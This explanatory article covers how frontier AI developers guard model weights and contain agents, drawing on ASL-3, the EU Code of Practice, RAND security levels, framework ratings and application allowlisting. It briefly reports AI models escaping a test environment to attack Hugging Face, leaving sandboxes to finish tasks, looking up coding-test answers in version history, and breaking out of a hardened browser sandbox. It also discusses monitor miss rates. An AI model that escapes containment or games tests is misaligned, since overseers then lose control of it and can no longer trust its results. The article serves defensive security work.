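# Deployment and containment mitigations for frontier AI systems, including application allowlisting

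## What is protected, and against whom

Deployment and containment mitigations are measures that developers of frontier AI models take to prevent theft of a dangerous model, misuse by its users, and actions by the model itself that exceed the limits its developers have set. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of the measures come from ordinary computer security. For example, a company may require a second person's approval before anyone opens a sensitive system, or use application allowlisting, an operating system rule that lets only approved programs run on a device. Others are newer and exist because models can now take actions as well as answer questions.

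### Weights, running models and agents

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples, and almost everything the model can do depends on their final values. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

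A model's weights are a set of files, which makes them easier to secure than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, contrasts them with the know-how behind a model. A company can keep its weights on secured servers, whereas know-how sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. But a thief can also steal the complete files. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), called the weights a developer's "crown jewels", since whoever takes them gets the result of its investment in data, algorithms and computing power without paying for it.

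People can use a model without having its weights. When someone types a request into a chatbot, the developer's servers run the model and send back only the answer. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can filter, refuse or record it, or close the user's account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without those checks, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests.

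Some developers publish their models' weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on these open-weight models "effectively meaningless". Theft is a concern for closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which people can use only through a company's servers. A thief who copied the weights would be in the same position as an open-weight user, and the developer could not cut off the thief's access by closing an account.

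An agent is a model that pursues a goal by using tools. Developers surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser or a computer's command line. The model plans a step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the loop continues with much less human oversight than a chat has. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's computer and can access the user's files, command line and network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a coding agent without this access would be of limited use.

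### Theft, misuse and unauthorized action

An intruder might trick an employee into giving up a password, use that account to reach the servers that store the model's weights, and copy the files out over the network. The thief could then run the model without monitoring for as long as they liked. Lasting access matters, as Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), because making a biological or chemical weapon is slow and failure-prone, and a model would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long period.

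Misuse occurs when a person with legitimate access asks the model for something harmful. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News. The company could find those accounts because the model was running on its own systems. Theft of the weights would therefore also undo the protections against misuse, so even a developer with excellent filters has to guard the weights.

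Unauthorized action is harm that the model does without anyone asking for it. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools. Smaller cases are more common. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside can reach) to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers do not expect better models to eliminate the problem. A more capable model makes fewer plain errors but is better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

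These threats can overlap in practice. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them. This could count as either misuse or unauthorized action. Anthropic puts outside attackers in a separate category, alongside user misuse and model misbehaviour. The classification often makes little difference to the defender. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside the sandbox can send it out, whoever or whatever prompted the attempt.

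### Three meanings of "model access"

Many of the measures apply to devices "with model access", and the phrase can mean three quite different computers.

The protected system can be a computer from which someone can reach the model's weights, such as the laptop of an engineer who maintains the servers that hold them. An intruder who controls the laptop can try to copy the weights by acting as the engineer, so the developer needs to keep hostile programs off the machine and have protections that still work if that fails. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the permission expires automatically.

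It can also mean a computer from which someone uses an unreleased model, or one with some of its restrictions removed. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so a stolen laptop doesn't contain a copy of them. But an intruder can use the model without the usual refusals until somebody notices and cuts off the account. Protection therefore depends on checking identities, monitoring how people use the model and withdrawing access quickly. Many of these computers belong to outsiders, such as the vetted organisations that Anthropic exempts from certain filters after checking, among other things, that they have basic security in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests requiring good security practice from users with enhanced access, because an attacker could otherwise get in through them.

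The protected device can also be a computer that runs a model as an agent. In this case the model, which may be an ordinary public release, is the threat to the device and everything the device can reach. Blocking unapproved programs helps less here, because the agent works through programs the user has already approved, especially the command line. It helps more to run the agent in a sandbox and use egress control, which limits where data may go and how much may leave.

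One laptop can fit all three descriptions. If a researcher with access to the weights runs a coding agent on the same laptop, and nothing separates the agent from the researcher's login, the agent can reach whatever the researcher can. The protections for each kind of access then have to work at the same time.

### Deployment and containment

Deployment mitigations limit who may use a model and what it will do for them. They include identity checks, refusals and filters on dangerous requests. Containment mitigations either keep intruders from taking the weights, as second approvals and egress control do, or keep a running model from reaching systems it has not been given access to, as sandboxes do. The distinction does not depend on whether a model has been released, because developers also deploy models internally, where staff can misuse them too.

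Developers do not label these mitigations consistently. In 2025, Anthropic paired a Deployment Standard against misuse with a Security Standard against theft. Its engineers later used "containment" only for limits on a running agent. The Frontier Model Forum classes sandboxing as access control, alongside user verification, and excludes organisational security from its scope. Comparing measures across such documents by what they prevent is therefore more useful than comparing them by label.

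Monitoring that can stop an agent is both a deployment and a containment mitigation. For Astra, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI runs a set of classifiers (smaller models trained to sort content) that check the agent's reasoning and actions and halt activity that looks unauthorized. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the same kind of monitoring inside the company and in the public product. Suppose an agent starts probing another firm's network. If the user told it to, halting it enforces a limit on what the model will do for people, which is deployment. If the agent did so on its own, halting it keeps a running model away from systems it was not given, which is containment. The monitor works without distinguishing the two cases. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats detection and intervention as a defence against both misuse and misaligned models.

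Anthropic's engineers distinguish containment, which limits what an agent can do, from supervision, which watches what it does. They separate the two because supervision can miss things. Claude Code's automatic mode, which decides which of the agent's actions may go ahead, catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour before it happens and misses about one case in six. A sandbox with no network connection can have flaws, but it has no miss rate of that kind. Monitoring can support containment but is a poor substitute for it, and OpenAI presents monitoring as a second layer behind the model's own training.

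### An example of a threat model: ASL-3

Before choosing measures, a developer needs a threat model, which is an account of what it is protecting, who might attack and by what routes. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to state part of this as a Security Goal. One of the more detailed public examples is the threat model behind AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections Anthropic activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed them and called the step precautionary. The security half of ASL-3 concerns the model's weights and divides attackers as follows.

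| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Groups outside government | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown flaws |
| States | Broad campaigns with no particular target | Programmes that single out Anthropic, for instance through new attack methods or a compromised insider |
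| Employees | People with no access, standing or temporary, to systems that process the weights | People who have such access or can request it, and insiders whom a state has compromised |

In the row on employees, "sophisticated" insiders include even those who can only request temporary access to the weights, so the protection promised under the standard does not cover theft by the staff best placed to commit it. The requirement for a second approval still applies to these staff, and Anthropic said that it would keep strengthening its defences against insiders, but it did not claim to stop them.

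Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it judged that the model should not add much to their ability to do harm. This reasoning fits the capability that ASL-3 addressed, helping people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since a state already has its own specialists. It is weaker for a model that is good at hacking, because even a state with skilled hackers gains if it can attack faster and on a larger scale. It also doesn't apply to a state that wants the weights for their commercial or strategic value. In a letter to AI companies dated 30 April 2026, published by the Office of Senator Banks, US senators called weights an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party and asked how the companies vet and monitor staff with privileged access.

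Anthropic listed six routes of attack:

1. Employee devices: malicious software, password theft through phishing, or theft of the laptop or phone itself.
2. The supply chain: tampering with software libraries, development tools or cloud providers on which the company relies.
3. Physical attack: breaking into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coercing an employee to help.
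4. Cloud systems: attacks on servers that face the internet, on the interfaces that serve the model, or on badly configured services.
5. Privilege escalation: widening a limited but legitimate access until it reaches the weights.
6. Exfiltration: getting the data out, over the network, through a compromised device or through an outside service.

Routes 1 to 4 are ways in, route 5 is movement inside and route 6 is the way out. An outside intruder needs a way in and a way out, and usually some movement between them, so a defender who fails to keep the intruder out has further chances to stop the attack. Application allowlisting guards route 1. The list of six routes is coarse. RAND's 2024 report identified 38 distinct attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The list also assumes a human attacker and omits a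 model that acts on its own.

### The Critical threshold

A year later that omission mattered. OpenAI has used a Preparedness Framework since December 2023 to decide which safeguards a model needs at which level of dangerous capability. For cybersecurity the framework has a High and a Critical level, and a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended, real and critical systems, with no human help.
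- It can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on a well-defended target when a person gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Although OpenAI had not established that Astra reached the Critical level, it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. Most of these controls are containment measures, and they applied before Astra had any outside customers.

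On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then tested it on 20 newer ones, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system.

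OpenAI tested its own model here, and ran at least some of the tests on a version with wider cyber access than the default product. The browser result still bears directly on containment, because developers hold agents in sandboxes and this model could break out of a well-defended one. OpenAI accordingly named two ways Astra could cause severe harm, through malicious users and through its own unauthorized actions, and stated that the second danger exists during internal development as much as after release. It judged its safeguards sufficient to release Astra, with the most advanced cyber capabilities open at first only to a small group of testers.

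## Mitigation objectives, and what counts as meeting one

OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient to release Astra. An outsider can't evaluate that judgment without knowing what the safeguards had to achieve. A mitigation objective states the required result separately from the measure meant to produce it. For example, the objective might be that nobody copies the weights to a computer the company doesn't manage, and one measure for meeting it is an alert that goes off when somebody tries.

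Companies run different systems, which is one reason to keep a mitigation objective separate from the measures used to meet it. Suppose one company lets engineers handle weights from their laptops. It could put access rules on every machine that stores weights and set an alert for any copy to an outside device. Another company keeps its weights on a closed group of servers from which no laptop can download anything. It may have no such alert and would lose points on a checklist that required one, although its weights are probably harder to copy.

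A company can also have the required measure in place without achieving the objective. Its alert for copying of model weights may go to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, or cover the main data centre but not a backup. An auditor who checks only that the alert exists will pass the company in both cases. Finding the problem takes more work, because the auditor has to establish whether someone could copy the weights unnoticed, either by trying it or by thinking through how a thief would. Objectives are therefore harder to check than a list of required tools, and easier for a company to interpret in its own favour.

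### The Security Goal in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice sets fixed objectives but allows different measures for meeting them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most advanced models. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules discussed here, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

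The *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to few companies. Its drafters assumed about 5 to 15, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's unofficial web copy.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) starts from an overall commitment that providers will protect their models and the physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. The commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by taking it.

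Measure 6.1 requires the provider to define a Security Goal that specifies which threat actors its security measures should protect against. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects. It must also take into account the current and expected capabilities of the provider's models.

The measure does not specify how capable those attackers are. It covers states only as "other expected threat actors", so a provider has some room to argue that it does not expect a determined state to attack it. A signatory could also interpret the insider requirement narrowly by copying the scope of ASL-3, which excludes employees with access to the weights, into its Security Goal. Measure 6.1 alone does not settle whether that would be enough, but the overall commitment to keep the risks acceptable gives a regulator grounds to object.

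Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. A provider may replace a listed measure, for example because its computer systems work differently, but only with one that achieves the same objective. It may also introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable.

The provider must justify its choices in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office (the Commission body that oversees these rules) before the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow outside guidance such as RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Whenever the provider replaces a measure, it must also justify how the new one achieves the original objective.

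### Objectives and measures in Appendix 4

The entries in Appendix 4 share one form: an objective, the word "through", and then a measure marked (a). The permission to substitute applies only to the part marked (a). The table gives examples from the first four parts of the appendix. (The fifth part deals with assurance, meaning checks that the other measures work.)

| Part | Objective | Listed measure |
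|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Prevent unauthorised access to the network | Strong control of identities and access, including logins that need more than a password |
| 4.1 | Reduce the risk of malware infection and malicious use of portable devices | Policies on removable media, such as USB sticks |
| 4.1 | Reduce the risk that someone exploits a software flaw or runs malicious code | Regular software updates |
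| 4.2 Unreleased weights | Account for every stored copy | A secure internal register of the devices and locations that hold weights |
| 4.2 | Prevent unauthorised copying to devices the company does not manage | Access management on all devices that store weights, with alerts for such copying |
| 4.2 | Prevent unauthorised access to weights in use | Confidential computing where appropriate, which uses special hardware to shield data while a computer works on it |
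| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation of only the software and people that need it, with a check at least every six months |
| 4.3 | Reduce the risk that weights leave through an interface | Hardened interfaces, for example with a limit on the rate of output |
| 4.4 Insiders | Protect the weights from people who seek a job in order to reach them | Background checks on staff and contractors who have or might obtain access |
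| 4.4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes around models |
| 4.4 | Reduce the risk of sabotage to training and use | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |

Part 4.4 covers theft and sabotage "carried out by models" as well as by employees, so a signatory has to plan for a model acting as an insider, a threat that Anthropic's 2025 list of attack routes omitted.

The objectives mainly use two verbs, "prevent" and "reduce", which set very different standards. If these are taken literally, a company fails to "prevent" unauthorised access if one intruder gets in, but it has "reduced" a risk if it makes any improvement at all. None of the objectives in the table includes a number or a named attacker, so they are best read together with the Security Goal. On that reading, the company has to prevent access by the attackers it has said it will stop, and reduce the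 other risks enough to stop those attackers. A company with an undemanding Security Goal can then meet every objective in the appendix fairly easily.

Some of the listed measures also fall well short of their objectives. Software updates fix flaws that the software's makers have found, but they do little to stop a malicious program that an employee is tricked into running. Application allowlisting, which Appendix 4 doesn't name, serves the same objective in a different way. The register of copies has a similar gap because a thief won't record a stolen copy.

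Every company has to explain in general how its measures meet the Security Goal, but one that replaces a listed measure with something better also has to justify the replacement against the specific objective. This gives a busy compliance team an incentive to choose the listed measure even where it is weaker. The drafters tried to counter this in the Code's opening principles, which recognise equal or better results by other means as an advance that others should consider adopting.

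The measures are also likely to become outdated sooner than the objectives. A rule that stored weights need at least 256-bit encryption is easy to check, but someone has to revisit it as computers and attacks change. The objective behind it, that only authorized people can read the stored files, will still make sense in ten years. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

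### Attacker levels: RAND and ASL-3

Two companies can write Security Goals in such different words that nobody can tell which is more demanding. RAND's 2024 report on model weights offers a common scale. It has five security levels, each tied to the strongest kind of attack that a system could probably withstand:

- SL1: attempts by amateurs.
- SL2: opportunistic efforts by professional hackers.
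- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

RAND recommends measures for each level, but the level itself is a claim about the outcome. It is therefore useful as a target but hard to measure. If nobody has stolen a company's weights, the company may have reached SL4, or it may have reached only SL2 and been lucky. Implementing RAND's recommended measures and surviving a skilled red team are both indirect evidence of a level.

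Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard also starts from attackers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 2.2, required it to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights, and then listed who was in scope. To show that it had reached this standard, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria:

1. Threat modelling: work out which threats, valuable assets and routes of attack matter, using established methods.
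2. Security frameworks: follow recognised security standards, and extend them where needed, to cover matters such as access control and monitoring.
3. Audits: plan how to assess the design and working of the security programme, including with independent experts.
4. Third-party environments: document how models meet the other criteria even when they run on a partner's systems.

These criteria mostly describe work that a competent security team does. Meeting them makes it more likely that Anthropic reaches the target, and an outsider could check at least some of them, but a criminal gang could still steal the weights of a company that satisfied all four. The target and the criteria therefore need to be assessed separately. Someone who concludes that Anthropic "meets ASL-3" because it has done its threat modelling and planned its audits has assessed only the criteria.

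ASL-3 and SL3 are different targets despite the shared number. ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, because RAND places insiders at the same security level as cybercrime syndicates. ASL-3 requires slightly more protection against states, because it includes their broad, untargeted campaigns.

### Key control indicators

Risk managers in other industries have another way to state a target, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on how each company will handle dangerous models.

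A key risk indicator measures how much danger there is, usually by how well a model does at something harmful. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work. If the risk indicator passes a threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own threshold. For example, a company could decide that once a model gives real help with biological weapons, attempts to trick it past its refusals must succeed less than 1% of the time. Containment and deployment each have their own indicators.

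The full assessment used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three areas and another for governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered it moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if it left almost no room for improvement. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

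Stelling and colleagues graded companies' targets for protection separately from their measures, which makes the results useful here. The median company scored 18% overall, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table uses the scores from their 2026 revision.

| Company | Overall | Containment target | Containment measures | Deployment target | Deployment measures |
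|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 5% | 40% | 43% | 40% |
| G42 | 24% | 45% | 34% | 25% | 30% |
| Meta | 21% | 38% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 63% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 49% | 5% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 74% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% | 25% | 19% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 13% | 30% | 5% | 19% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
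| Naver | 10% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 13% | 19% | 5% | 15% |

The companies that state the clearest containment targets mostly differ from those that describe the best containment measures. Amazon scores highest for measures because its framework spends nearly three pages on its security systems and names specific encryption standards, but the framework is much vaguer about what those systems must achieve. Google DeepMind scores highest for targets, largely because it ties its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels and explains the pairing, but it gives less detail about how it will reach those levels. OpenAI described its containment measures for High-capability models in some detail but declined to state how much containment would be sufficient.

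An outsider who reads only Amazon's framework can check whether the encryption is there but not whether it is enough. Google DeepMind's framework defines "enough" but gives the reader little to inspect. Assessing a company properly requires specific measures, a standard for judging them, and an argument that the measures meet the standard, which is usually missing. Amazon scored highest for showing that its containment measures were sufficient, receiving 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of them. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

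Deployment targets lack numbers. No company scored above 10% on measurable thresholds, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on its safeguards. This is surprising because a developer can attack its own filters thousands of times and count the failures, whereas it can't run repeated trials of state-sponsored theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment target was that people with realistic access and resources would be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a given test result meets that target.

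The grading does not always distinguish clearly between targets and measures. Meta got 75% for its written containment targets, partly because it committed to restricting access to a small number of experts. That commitment looks more like a measure, because a company can limit access to twenty people and still lose the weights through one of them.

The scores have other limitations. They are based on documents, so they underrate companies whose security is stronger than their frameworks suggest and overrate those whose security is weaker. Companies also get credit for having a target, whether or not it is a good one. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which then received 90% for its written containment targets, the highest score of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers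 can check the grading. Such bias would not easily explain the sharp difference between targets and measures, which appears both in companies that did well overall and in those that did badly.

### What happens when a company misses its target

A target constrains a company only if missing it has consequences. Stelling and colleagues therefore also graded each company on whether it would halt development if its protections fell short, and none scored above 50%.

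Anthropic was one of four companies at 50%. Version 2.2 of its policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not meet the required standard. The commitment was softer for models already in use. The company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels, and would withdraw the model only as a last resort. The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

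In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety plans, and Risk Reports, which set out how much risk it thinks its models pose.

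Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a critic who showed that the company's security fell below the ASL-3 standard could point to a promise to stop training stronger models. Under version 3, the same evidence would still embarrass Anthropic and matter to a regulator, but it no longer triggers a pause that the company must carry out whatever its competitors are doing. Anthropic publicly explained its reasons for the change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrasted this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which had both weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification.

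Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again. The signatory writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk itself, but it has to justify both the criteria and its decision to the AI Office.

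### Does the measure work, and will it keep working?

Appendix 3.3 of the Code deals with how to test a protection. A provider has to take three things into account:

1. How far its mitigations work as planned.
2. How far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, or could be doing so now.
3. How likely their effectiveness is to change in the future.

How much testing a mitigation needs depends on how much the provider relies on it to judge a model's risk acceptable. If that judgment depends mainly on a filter that blocks questions about weapons, the provider has to test the filter thoroughly, including against people who are trying to get around it. It can spend less time testing a filter that hardly affects the judgment.

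Appendix 3.3 covers only "safety mitigations", such as refusals, filters and staged access. Security measures fall under a different commitment, probably because the appendix is about model evaluations, which can show whether a filter works but not whether an intruder could get into the data centre.

The questions still apply to security measures, and other parts of the Code come close to requiring providers to ask them. Under Measure 4.1, a provider deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a safety margin in case safety *and security* mitigations are circumvented, deactivated or subverted. Under Measure 1.3, it must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that either kind of mitigation has become materially less effective. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, offers a template for a safety framework that draws mainly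 on the Code. The template also covers the effectiveness of both kinds of mitigation under a single heading, after the headings for safety mitigations and security mitigations.

But the answers are harder to get for security. On the second question, a developer can search its records for attempts to beat a filter, but a skilled thief tries to leave no record. "We know of no circumvention" is therefore decent evidence about a closely monitored filter but much weaker evidence about theft, because a company could say it in good faith after a theft it hadn't detected.

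The third question also needs a broader answer. A filter gets weaker when people find new ways around it, but a security measure can get weaker even if nobody changes it, because attackers improve, someone finds a flaw in the underlying software, or the person who understood the system leaves. A sandbox that contains this year's model may also fail to contain the next one, as OpenAI's tests of Astra on a hardened browser suggest. A security review should therefore state which attackers and which model it covers, and the developer shouldn't rely on it after either has changed much.

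The first question is the easiest to transfer, if "as planned" refers to the objective. A software update system works as planned in the narrow sense if it installs updates. But the objective in Appendix 4.1 is to reduce exploitation of flaws, and a system that installs every update three months late does that poorly.

### The dispute over cloud providers

All of this came to a head in an argument about Anthropic. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, claimed that the company did not meet its own ASL-3 standard because staff of its cloud providers could reach the weights. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies, and some of those companies develop competing models. The argument depends on four premises:

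1. ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Copies of the weights are on servers that the cloud providers own and run.
3. Some employees of a cloud provider can get physical or administrative access to those servers, and a skilled team with that access could extract the weights.
4. If a cloud provider set out to take the weights, the people it used would count as a corporate espionage team under the standard.

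If all four are true, Anthropic is exposed to an attacker it promised to stop. The standard concerns protection against attempts, so a company can fall short of it even if no provider has tried anything and the company has lost nothing.

The first premise comes from the published scope, and the second describes how cloud computing works. The third is a technical claim about particular machines. Confidential computing partly aims to address this problem by shielding data from whoever operates the computer. Its effectiveness against someone with unlimited time and physical access to the machine is a separate question, and outsiders don't know which protections Anthropic has on which servers.

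Anthropic staff responded by addressing the standard's scope, which bears on the fourth premise. A technician at a cloud provider is not an Anthropic employee but is in much the same position as the insiders the standard excludes, with legitimate access that outsiders lack. If the standard excludes such technicians too, the fourth premise fails, and Anthropic never promised to remove the exposure, even though it is real.

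This reading has some merit, since it would be strange if ASL-3 offered no protection against Anthropic's own engineers with access but full protection against another company's. But it fits a technician acting alone much better than it fits a company. If a rival's executives assigned a team to take the weights, most people would call that corporate espionage, and describing the whole firm as an insider would be a stretch. A reader who saw "corporate espionage teams" on the list would probably assume that the term covered the large technology companies with the strongest commercial motive.

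The criterion on third-party environments resolves only part of the disagreement. Anthropic has to document how models on a partner's servers meet the same criteria, which rules out the simplest defence, that security there is the partner's business. But those criteria exclude the same attackers as before, so it is still an open question whether the provider's staff are among the attackers covered or those excluded.

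There is also disagreement about whether deterrence counts as protection. A cloud provider that stole a customer's weights would risk lawsuits, criminal charges and the loss of other customers. These risks make theft unlikely, and a company can reasonably consider them when deciding where to run its models. But they don't raise the security level, because ASL-3 and RAND's levels both concern how well a system withstands an attempt, not how likely one is.

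Based on the published wording, the critic has the better case about an organised effort by a cloud provider, and Anthropic has the better case about a lone technician. Anthropic could have avoided most of the argument by stating whether its scope included the staff and management of its cloud providers. It would then have had to either show that its protections hold against them or admit that it was relying on their good behaviour.

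## How application allowlisting works on a device

Application allowlisting lets only approved programs run on a device. It is the most direct way for a developer to control which programs run on the laptops it gives its staff. Anthropic calls the measure binary allowlisting (a binary is a program file that a computer can run directly), Microsoft calls it application control, and older guides call it whitelisting.

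### Allowlisting and antivirus

An allowlist is a list of the programs that may run on a device. The device blocks all others, including programs that nobody has classified yet. Conventional antivirus software, by contrast, blocks programs on a list of harmful ones and lets everything else run.

An allowlist blocks any program the developer hasn't approved, including one that a criminal gang has newly written for a single theft of model weights. Conventional antivirus would let that program run because no antivirus company has seen it. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for US federal agencies by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes that allowlisting can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus against unknown malicious software, because attackers increasingly tailor their programs to the target.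 The guide bases this claim on how the two methods work and gives no measurements with it. Many antivirus products now also look for suspicious behaviour, so the difference is probably smaller than it was in 2015.

An allowlist also stops software that is merely unapproved, such as an outdated video player with a flaw that an intruder could exploit.

A gap in an antivirus list lets an attacker in, often without anyone noticing, whereas a gap in an allowlist stops an employee from working, and the company hears about it within minutes. Administrators are therefore under constant pressure to approve more programs, and much of the work of running an allowlist is handling these requests without approving too much.

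### What happens when someone opens a program

Santa is an open-source allowlisting tool for Macs. Google created it in 2014 to protect its own computers, and North Pole Security, a company that Santa's original creators founded, took over its development in 2024. Suppose an engineer downloads a note-taking app and opens it. According to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, Santa then handles the launch as follows:

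1. Santa intercepts the launch, and the app has to wait for its decision.
2. Santa works out the app's identity. It computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and reads the digital signature that shows which developer released it.
3. Santa looks for a matching rule, from the narrowest kind to the broadest. It starts with rules for one exact version, then tries rules for one app from one developer, then rules for a signing certificate, and finally rules for everything from that developer. The first match decides.
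4. If no rule matches, Santa applies some general conditions. For example, the company can block or allow every program in a particular folder.
5. If the app's status is still unknown, the result depends on the mode. Monitor mode lets the app run and Lockdown mode blocks it. Standalone mode holds it until the user approves it with a fingerprint, a security key or a password.
6. If the app may run, Santa remembers the decision so that the next launch is faster. If not, it can show the engineer a message that explains the block.

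Google stated in Santa's original documentation that the tool also logs every launch and stores unknown or denied programs in a database. If a company finds a malicious file on one laptop, it can use these records to search for the same hash on all the others.

The order in which a tool checks its rules can change the outcome. In Santa, a company can block everything from one developer but still allow a single app, because Santa checks the rule for the app first. A comparable Windows tool, App Control for Business (formerly Windows Defender Application Control), processes every rule that forbids a program before any rule that allows one, according to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*. The same pair of rules would therefore block the app on Windows.

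By default, an App Control policy on Windows restricts only drivers and other code that runs in the core of the operating system. It restricts ordinary programs only if the company turns on a further option, so an auditor who confirms that App Control is on hasn't yet confirmed that it would stop a program that an employee downloads.

On Red Hat's version of Linux, a background service called fapolicyd controls which programs can run. It reads numbered rule files in order. Rules for software updaters and trusted programs come early, and rules that deny execution come near the end.

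All three tools mainly control whether a program may start. They have much less control over what an approved program does afterwards, which is the method's main gap.

### Ways to identify a program

An allowlist is only as reliable as its method of recognising programs. The four common methods check different things about a program and take different amounts of work.

| Method | What a match establishes | Upkeep | After an update |
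|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is identical to the one the company approved | A new entry for every version | The program stops working until someone adds the new hash |
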